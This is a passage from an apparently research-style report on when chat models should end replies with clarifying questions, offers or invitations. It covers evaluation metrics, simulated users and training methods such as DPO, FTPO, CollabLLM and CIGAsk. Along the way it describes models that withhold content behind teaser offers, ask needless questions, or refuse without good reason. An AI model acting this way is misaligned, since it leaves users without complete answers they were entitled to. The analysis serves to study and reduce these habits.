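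An earlier answer may be out of date, though. If a traveler gives January dates and later mentions a midsummer festival, the contradiction is worth asking about. Passing the test also doesn't show that a question is needed. For example, the user probably hasn't said what they are looking forward to, but the model doesn't need to know. And a transcript may omit information that the model had from a calendar or saved memories.

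*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) includes a checklist for a similar decision, whether an AI interviewer should ask a follow-up question. After each answer, the interviewer considers whether the person answered completely, whether anything needs clarifying, and whether it has already asked too many follow-ups on the topic. These three checks would also suit a chat model. The fourth, whether a deeper follow-up would provide valuable insights, suits an interviewer because its job is to collect detailed answers. A judge who applied it to ordinary chats would approve many questions that don't help the user.

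**Uptake rate** is the share of closing questions or offers that users answer or accept in their next message. It is the only one of the four measures based on what users did, but neither a "yes" nor silence is easy to interpret.

A user who leaves may be satisfied, annoyed or interrupted. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a chat model for help with a purchase. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message about that purchase, and the transcript can't show whether they bought anything. Even when a user does write again, a new request about something else doesn't answer the closing question. In the study, 23 conversations had at least two user messages but only 18 had a follow-up on the same purchase, so counting every later message would have overstated the follow-ups.

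When a user says "yes" to a closing offer, the model may have left the answer incomplete. If a user asks which of two phones costs less over two years, and the reply lists monthly prices and ends with "Would you like me to add them up?", most users will accept. The high uptake rate would make the offer look helpful, even though the reply should have included the totals.

In one experiment, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of each answer before having a model write the user's next message. On school math problems, the share of genuine follow-ups from GLM-4.7, a Zhipu AI model, rose from 1.0% to 55.0%. One of the messages was "Complete your answer." People would probably also ask for the missing part.

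A user may also say "yes" to a lucky guess. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the ClariQ competition in which a user types only "Zurich zoo". The system asks whether they want the opening hours, and they don't. It then asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, and the delighted user says it is reading their mind. The competition had people rate relevance and naturalness separately because a question can match what the user wants even when, as here, nothing in the conversation suggested it. A system that asks questions like this will usually guess wrong.

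Under these tests, a clarifying question counts as needed if the answer isn't already available, likely answers would change the result, and the information is worth the effort of answering. A teaser counts as unneeded, but the judges should note separately that the reply was incomplete. If users often answer questions that the judges called unneeded, someone should reread those conversations to check the labels.

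### Can a model stand in for the user?

The answer-change test needs more than one user reply, but a transcript contains at most one. Having a model write the replies would be quicker than recruiting people. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested how well models do this by default.

A chat model receives a conversation as text with markers that show whose turn it is. Normally the program stops after the model's reply and waits for the user. The researchers instead added the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model write the user's next message. A judge counted that message as genuine only if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. The researchers tested 11 models with publicly available weights on math problems, science questions and writing instructions.

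When the program always took the most probable token, most of the models almost never wrote a genuine user follow-up. The largest Qwen model answered 96.8% of the math problems correctly but wrote a genuine follow-up to only 0.8% of its own answers. Qwen models usually repeated the original request, and the gpt-oss models usually restated the answer they had just given. More random sampling raised the follow-up rate for some models. At a temperature of 1, a mid-sized Qwen model's rate rose from 0% to 22% on the same problems.

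One experiment is close to the subject of closing lines. The researchers added a generic question, such as "What do you think?" or "Any questions?", to the end of each answer and had the models write the next user message again. These are the results on IFBench, a set of instruction-following tasks:

| Model | Genuine follow-ups without the question | With the question | Messages whose text changed |
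|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 25.7% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 6.0% | 97.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.7% | 4.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

When gpt-oss-120b simulates the user, a generic question seems to bring out many more reactions, but it brings out fewer with another model. A researcher who used only gpt-oss-120b might conclude that generic questions get people talking.

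Some of the reactions were useful. In a similar set of tasks, GLM-4.7 wrote a poem about a eucalyptus tree. After "What do you think?", the simulated user praised the poem but pointed out that the request had been for at least 350 words. Without the question, the model simulating the user wrote planning notes instead of a user message. A real user might well have noticed that the poem was too short without being asked.

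The results also depend heavily on training. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on collaborative conversations raised its rate on IFBench from 1.0% to 48.0% but lowered its math accuracy from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reward-based training raised the rate to 10.0% and preserved the accuracy. Neither method directly taught the model to write user messages.

The study measures whether a model can react to a reply, and Shekkizhar and colleagues don't claim that the model's messages match what a real user would write. The study's follow-up rates therefore can't replace uptake rates. For the answer-change test, writing out the possible answers, such as "winter" and "summer", is safer than letting a model continue as the user, because the model may not answer the question.

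### How generic is the wording?

A language model can put a number on how closely an ending fits its conversation.

The idea comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Their early chatbot, trained on film subtitles, preferred "I don't know" as an answer to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?". The phrase is common in any conversation, so a model that looks for the most probable reply will choose it often. They corrected for this by subtracting how probable the reply was in general:

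score = log p(reply | message) − log p(reply)

They used the score to choose better replies. The same subtraction can measure an ending that a model has already written:

genericness score = log₂ p(ending | this conversation) − log₂ (average of p(ending | conversation) over other conversations)

A low score means a generic ending. To calculate it, a researcher needs a model that reports its token probabilities. The model reads the conversation up to the end of the answer, and the researcher multiplies the probabilities it gives to each token of the ending. The researcher then puts the same ending after the answers in, say, 200 other conversations and averages the results. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and each extra bit means the ending is twice as likely here as elsewhere. These probabilities are invented:

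| Ending | Probability here | Average elsewhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me know if you need anything else." | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 bits |
| "Would you like a second list for the children?" | 0.01 | 0.00001 | About 10 bits |

The invitation is ten times as likely as the offer in this conversation, but it scores much lower because it is nearly as likely in other conversations.

The probabilities have to be averaged before the logarithm is taken. Suppose the invitation has a probability of 0.10 in its own conversation and in nine of the ten others, but one in a million in the last, perhaps because the user there has just said goodbye. The average over the ten others is 0.09, so the score is 0.15 bits. Averaging the logarithms instead would give 1.66 bits, and one unusual conversation would make a stock phrase look fairly specific.

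The score also depends on which other conversations are used for comparison. The children's list is highly specific compared with chats about tax and cooking. If the other conversations were all packing lists for families and the average probability there were 0.005, its score would be only 1 bit. A study should therefore describe its comparison set and use the same one for every model.

The score can be misleading for very improbable endings. An ending with a probability of 10⁻¹² in its conversation and 10⁻¹⁵ elsewhere also scores 10 bits, although it is very unlikely in both places. Li and colleagues had a related problem when they used the score to choose replies. Subtracting the general probability penalized fluent sentences as well as generic ones, so their chatbot sometimes selected ungrammatical replies. They reduced this problem by applying the penalty only to the first few words.

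An ending with a low score can still be useful. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) examined 146 follow-up questions that human interviewers asked to find out what people wanted from a piece of software. Someone could have written 71 of them without knowing anything said earlier. The interviewers also asked "what else" questions, much like the one that brought out patients' other concerns. A teaser about an item that visitors to Oslo forget would get a high score because it is very specific to the conversation, but that doesn't prove it is useful.

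### Swapping endings between conversations

People can check the genericness score with a swap test, which requires no token probabilities. Show a judge one answer and four endings, of which one is the original and three come from other conversations, and ask which belongs there. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If some endings are completely interchangeable and judges always recognize the rest, the interchangeable share is

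(1 − share of correct choices) / 0.75

At 55% correct, that comes to 60%.

A judge can often match an ending to its reply by topic alone. "Would you like this packing list as a table?" doesn't belong under a soup recipe, but a model could add it to every packing list it writes. Researchers should therefore do the swap twice, once across all topics and once among requests of the same kind. If judges can match an ending in the first round but not in the second, it is specific to the type of request rather than to the user.

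A model may also offer something after every reply in a conversation. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has AI systems build customer-service agents, and six of its 53 tasks include a rule about phrasing. One model judge checks that an agent doesn't start two messages in a conversation with the same template, and it could be adapted to catch repeated closing offers.

The judge gets only the openings, in order. It ignores names, dates and other details, so "I found the tablet order" and "I found the sneaker order" count as a repeat. Sharing one common word, such as "Yes" or "Please", isn't enough. For each repeat, the judge has to give the template, the message numbers and the wording it found, so a person can easily check its decisions.

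A judge that looks for repeated endings could treat "Would you like a list for the children?" and "Would you like a list for the car?" as the same template. It would have to allow for legitimate repeats, because a model that asks "Which month are you going?" and later "Which airline are you flying with?" may need both answers. Someone would still have to apply the tests of need to the repeats it finds.

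### Do the judges agree?

Agreement between judges can look high just because most endings fall into one category. If 8% of replies need a question and two judges each hand out that label at random to 8% of the replies, they will agree 85% of the time (0.08² + 0.92²). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

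A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.32.

In ClariQ, two annotators scored how much each request needed clarification, and a third settled disagreements. The kappa was 0.78, so people can label this fairly consistently, at least for short search requests.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also compared their model judges with people who didn't know which model had written a message or what the judges had decided. One set of 100 messages focused on difficult cases, and another had the usual mix.

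| Model judge | Agreement on difficult cases | Agreement on the ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% (κ = 0.255) | 79.0% (κ = 0.354) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87.0% (κ = 0.688) | 94.0% (κ = 0.766) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% (κ = 0.481) | – |

The largest model wasn't the best judge, so it isn't safe to choose a judge by size. Because the researchers didn't measure how often the people agreed with each other, it is unclear whether the remaining disagreements were the judge's mistakes or cases that people would also dispute.

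When few replies need a question, even a small error rate can make many of a judge's positive labels wrong. Suppose 80 of 1,000 replies need one. A judge that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 920 will flag 118 replies, 72 correctly and 46 wrongly. Nearly four in ten of its positive labels would be wrong, and a developer who trained a model on them would teach it to ask unnecessary questions.

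### The questions a model should have asked

A study that examines only endings can count unneeded questions but can't find missing ones. To find those, judges have to label the requests before seeing the model's replies, as ClariQ's annotators did. They rated each request from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (highly ambiguous). "What is average charitable donation?" got a 1, and "I'm looking for information on worm" got a 4.

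ClariQ labels the request "What is von Willebrand Disease?" a 3, although a chat model could just explain the disease. The label reflects how many things the user might want to know, and a good general answer may cover most of them. ClariQ's topics come from web search tests held between 2009 and 2014, when the usual result was a list of links. Anyone using its labels to test a current chat model should relabel requests like this one.

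The labels were also hard for models of the time to predict. On about 60 test requests, the best model had a precision of 0.60 (60% of its positive predictions were correct) and a recall of 0.66 (it found 66% of the actual positive cases).

The same two measures apply to a chat model's questions. In this invented example, 80 of 1,000 replies need a question. The developer then bans closing questions and reruns the same requests.

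| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a question | 400 | 20 |
| Needed questions asked | 60 | 10 |
| Unneeded questions asked | 340 | 10 |
| Needed questions missed | 20 | 70 |
| Precision | 15% | 50% |
| Recall | 75% | 12.5% |
| False-question rate | 37% | 1.1% |

The false-question rate is the share of replies that contain a question among the 920 that don't need one. The ban does very well on this rate and on precision, but it fails on recall because users now get only 10 of the 80 questions they need.

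Whether the ban looks like an improvement depends on which score is used to combine the numbers. The ban raises the share of correct decisions from 64% to 92%, but a model that never asked anything would also get 92%. The ban lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.25 to 0.20.

The ban removes 330 unneeded questions but also makes the model omit 50 more needed ones, so it is worthwhile only if omitting a needed question is less than 6.6 times as bad as asking an unneeded one. That may well be true for packing lists, but it probably isn't for a model that books flights.

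Precision also can't be compared between different sets of requests. If half of the requests needed a question, the model without the ban would have a precision of 67% instead of 15%, without any change in its behavior. Tests of clarifying questions often include many ambiguous requests, so a model can do well on them and still annoy people in ordinary use.

The table also suggests that the questions weren't purely ritual before the ban, though they depended far too weakly on whether one was needed. They appeared in 37% of the replies that didn't need a question and 75% of those that did.

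After the ban, the corresponding rates are 1.1% and 12.5%, so the remaining questions seem better targeted. But with only 20 questions left, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. To find out whether the remaining questions are good, a developer needs a larger sample, or one with more requests that call for a question.

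## What reduces unneeded endings without losing useful questions?

Penalizing unneeded questions during training can reduce them, and rewarding a model for the result of a whole conversation can teach it to ask more useful ones. No one appears to have shown that either method achieves both effects in a model that already tends to add unneeded endings. Nearly all the measurements are of clarifying questions, so there is very little evidence on closing offers and generic invitations.

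| Change in training | Tested on closing offers and invitations? | Tested on clarifying questions? | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or vary closing lines in example conversations | No | No | The filter may also remove useful questions |
| Add preference pairs that differ only in the ending | No | No | The model may learn always to stop |
| Suppress stock phrases | No, only on phrases in fiction | No | Another phrase may replace the old one |
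| Penalize unneeded content, whatever its wording | Perhaps, as "follow-up questions" | Yes, but without figures | Needed questions may disappear too |
| Reward what happens in later turns | No | Yes | The model may ask more unneeded questions |

### Changing the example conversations

If a developer removes closing lines from the example replies, the end marker more often comes right after the answer, and fine-tuning pushes the model to stop there too. The evidence that this would work is indirect. In the closest case, training data introduced a habit rather than removing one.

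The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to work with users on tasks that involve software tools. In some tasks, the simulated user left out information at first, so the model had to ask for it. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers blame the tool-use data, though other changes in the same training run could have contributed.

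The questions in those examples were useful, so adding contrasting examples is safer than deleting the questions. For each example in which a traveler leaves out the dates and gets a question, another could show a traveler who gives the dates and gets a list straight away.

Varying the wording of closing lines is a weaker remedy. If 55% of the examples have a closing line and a developer rewrites those lines in fifty different ways, 55% still have one. Each phrase becomes rarer, but users may see just as many closing lines.

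### Pairs that differ only in the ending

A developer could also copy a complete packing list, add an offer to the copy, and label the version without the offer as better. One way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log (π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log (π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the model before this training. As before, β controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

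Because both replies contain the same list, the list's probability cancels out of the loss. The loss then depends only on how likely the model is to stop after the plug adapter compared with adding the offer. Ordinary preference pairs can't isolate the ending this way.

If the preferred reply in every pair is the one without an ending, however, training doesn't reward useful questions. In some pairs, the preferred reply should be the one that ends with a useful question, such as the reply in the earlier lease example that asks about the user's other questions.

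### Suppressing overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to suppress phrases that models use far more often than people do. They tested both on fiction, where typical targets were the name "Elara" and "voice barely above a whisper", but did not test closing lines.

The first method leaves the model unchanged. A program watches the text as the model writes it, and when a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and picks again:

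new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (an almost complete ban). This method removed all the banned phrases, but it cut text generation speed by 69% to 96% when the list had thousands of phrases.

The second method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains the model to avoid banned phrases. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase. Training makes the phrase's first token less likely and several alternatives more likely, such as other names in place of "Elara". The adjustment stops once the alternatives are sufficiently more likely than the banned token, and a penalty keeps the probabilities of other tokens close to their original values.

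On Google's gemma-3-12b, FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns. A GPT-5 judge scored the model's writing at 67.3 to 68.9, compared with 67.8 before training. DPO on the same pairs removed about 81% and lowered the score to between 54.6 and 63.0. The banned lists contained 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, so DPO might do less damage if it targeted only closing lines, but anyone using it on endings should still check the rest of the reply.

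Paech and colleagues also checked whether a model could still use a banned phrase when a request required it. At a strength of 0.4, the first method removed 90% of the phrases from ordinary stories and allowed them when the user asked for them. This works because a model asked to write about tapestries has no good alternative to the word "tapestry".

A model can nearly always end its reply instead of asking a closing question. Suppose it gives "Would" a probability of 0.99 and the end marker 0.01. At a strength of 0.4, the ban reduces 0.99 to about 0.0001, so the reply almost always stops. The ban would therefore remove a useful closing question about as easily as a useless one.

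### Why another phrase takes over

Banning one closing phrase can lead a model to use another that serves the same purpose. In the earlier example, a model starts a closing line with "Let" 25% of the time, "If" 20% and "Would" 10%, and otherwise stops. If a developer bans "Let me know", the result depends on where the choice between continuing and stopping occurs.

| What follows the answer | Before the ban | After the ban, if the closing line follows directly | After the ban, if a line break comes first |
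|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me know…" | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| "If you want…" | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| "Would you like…" | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| The reply ends | 45% | 60% | 45% |

In the last column, the model has already started a new paragraph when the program detects the phrase. The program goes back only to "Let", where the model is no longer likely to end the reply, so the other two phrases replace the banned one completely. If the banned pattern included the line break, the program would go back to a point where the model could stop. FTPO has a similar weakness, because training will favor "If" and "Would" unless the end marker is among the alternatives.

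Paech and colleagues expected models to replace some banned phrases with new ones. Their procedure generates text, bans the overused phrases, then generates more text and looks for new overused phrases. They also cite translation research in which models responded to bans with small spelling changes or closely related words.

ChatGPT's shift from "Would you like" to "If you want" looks like one closing phrase replacing another, but OpenAI has not said what caused it. OpenAI's sample replies about archery also show that a reply can change in style and still end with a request. The reply from the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, ends with a question about whether the calculation is for a game, a story, physics or real archery, followed by "Either way, I can proceed with a safe version." GPT-5.3 Instant's reply starts with an answer but still ends with requests for details and an offer.

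An instruction can instead describe what the ending does. TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* gives one that tells ChatGPT not to suggest related topics, further detail or examples unless the user asks. Its writer found that this made such endings rarer but didn't eliminate them.

### Penalizing what an ending does

Beam's developers did something similar in training. They added two graders to the helpfulness part of the reward. One penalized unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalized withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering, or by refusing without good reason.

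With only the first grader, a model could avoid the penalty for a closing question by asking the question instead of writing the list. The second grader prevents this and might also catch teasers.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications. This is the most relevant result for unneeded endings, but the report gives no rate with that claim and doesn't separate offers from other follow-ups. Some of the lost clarifications could have been needed. The original tool tasks would be a good place to check, because in them the model has to ask for what the simulated user left out.

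OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce teasers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* links the update to complaints from users, some of whom said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Since OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the change, we can't learn from the update which method works.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

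The remaining methods try to reward useful questions, which ordinary preference labels fail to do. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, continue the conversation before labeling the reply. For a factual question that people interpret differently, they simulate one user for each accepted answer. Each simulated user replies to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answers. The label depends on how many users get the answer they wanted, and a direct answer is preferred if it satisfies just as many users as the clarifying question.

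They tested the method on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. These are the results for Llama 3, with answers scored by F1, which here measures how well the model's answers match the accepted ones:

| Model | F1 | Replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 24.8 | 1 |
| Always asks, after fine-tuning only | 31.5 | 2 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 30.9 | 2 |
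| Always asks, trained on later answers | 36.5 | 2 |
| Chooses, after fine-tuning only | 28.2 | 1.40 |
| Chooses, trained on later answers | 29.1 | 1.57 |

Labels based on later answers clearly improved the questions themselves. The gain was much smaller when the model could choose whether to ask. F1 rose by 0.9 points, while the model asked a question on 57% of requests, up from 40%.

The method was also only slightly better than chance at recognizing ambiguity. With Llama 2, its decisions to ask or answer matched people's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same number of questions. It did better at answering directly when a question was clear and the model knew the answer (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

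The tie rule penalizes a question only when the results with and without it are exactly equal. If a winter packing list suits 99 of 100 simulated travelers, and asking about the season first leads to a list that suits all 100, the rule favors asking, even though 99 travelers then have to answer a question that helps only one.

### CollabLLM and the reward for interaction

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

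score = success at the task − penalty for length + interactivity

A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding this score could encourage unneeded endings, because the judge may count "Would you like me to continue?" as interactive. The length penalty discourages such endings only slightly, since a closing line adds few tokens.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The table shows the version trained with DPO while it generated new conversations, alongside the original model with and without an instruction to ask clarifying questions.

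| Model | Similarity to the target document | Code that passed its tests | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

They also had 201 people write documents with one of these three models. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than users of the original model. They took 15.6% less time than users of the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions.

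The training also increased unneeded questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding tasks on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, without further training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

That tradeoff could be poor in ordinary use, where clear requests may be far more common. If 80 of 1,000 requests needed a question, these rates would produce about 29 more useful questions and 166 more unneeded ones.

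### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and how to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking a question whose answer helps.

In one example, a simulated user asked "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been instructed to clarify asked for more context. The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

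To score a question, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The copy estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's response in the conversation and once with that response removed. The difference is the counterfactual information gain:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the response) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

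If the response raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10. A response that only repeats the request leaves the probability about the same, so the gain is close to zero. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward in the first example is 0.33.

The reward for timing depends on people's labels of which requests are ambiguous:

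| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear request | −0.30 | 0 |

The final answer earns a third reward, based on how many words it shares with the correct one.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions. The model then made five attempts at each request, with up to three questions per attempt, and training favored the attempts that scored above the group's average. Rewards for timing and for the final answer applied to the whole attempt. Training also compared the gain from each question with the gains from the other questions in the group, and applied the result only to that question.

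GPT-4o simulated the user. It received the user's intended meaning, along with instructions to withhold all figures, give only the detail requested, push back on vague questions, and keep its responses under 20 words.

They trained and tested separate models on three datasets. PACIFIC, with questions about financial tables and text, has 15,087 training examples, and 16% of its questions are ambiguous. Abg-CoQA has 7,269, with 22% ambiguous. AmbigNQ, made up of general factual questions, has 19,244, with 79% ambiguous. These are the PACIFIC results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

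| Version | F1 of the final answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the timing reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

CIGAsk also beat fine-tuning alone on the other two datasets. F1 rose from 0.638 to 0.724 on Abg-CoQA, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1% on AmbigNQ.

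After fine-tuning, the model never asked clarifying questions, so CIGAsk taught it to ask them rather than to ask fewer. Only about 39% of the clarifying questions it then asked were about ambiguous requests, because most requests in PACIFIC are clear. The gain may also be partly responsible, since a response to a clarifying question can make the correct answer more likely even when the request was already clear. Without the gain, the model asked less often about both clear and ambiguous requests.

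Other models did much better with the same method. Gemma-2-9B asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. On two sets of general knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, the Qwen model asked a question 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, and its direct answers were about as accurate as before. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

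### Simulated users are too patient

All three methods train on simulated users who respond whenever the model asks something reasonable. Real users may ignore the question or leave.

For the traveler who probably wants a winter packing list, writing the list immediately was worth 0.86, and asking first was worth 0.90 after subtracting the effort of answering. If 10% of travelers see the question and leave with nothing, asking is worth only 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. Asking is better only if fewer than about 4% leave. A model trained with a user who never leaves can't learn to account for this risk.

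The CollabLLM study used real people, but they were paid and had to continue for at least eight turns, so they couldn't show annoyance by leaving early. One participant still complained that the instructed model asked the same questions "over and over", and another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

Simulated users can also make questions look more useful than they are. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 played the user and saw the correct answer before responding to the model's question. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, but a response could still hint at it. Such hints might help explain why asking for clarification raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues think clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear.

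A less capable simulator causes the opposite problem. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulator, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The Qwen simulator's responses were consistent with what the user meant in only one of eight cases checked. A 7-billion-parameter version gave consistent responses in all eight, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

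A simulated user who is too patient could make unneeded closing offers more common. If the simulated traveler says "yes" to every extra list, each offer leads to more content and a more engaged conversation, which a judge may reward. In a more realistic simulation, some travelers would accept the offer, some would ignore it, and many would leave once they had their packing list. A developer could estimate those shares by showing real users the same replies with and without the offer, then use the estimates to set how often the simulated traveler leaves.
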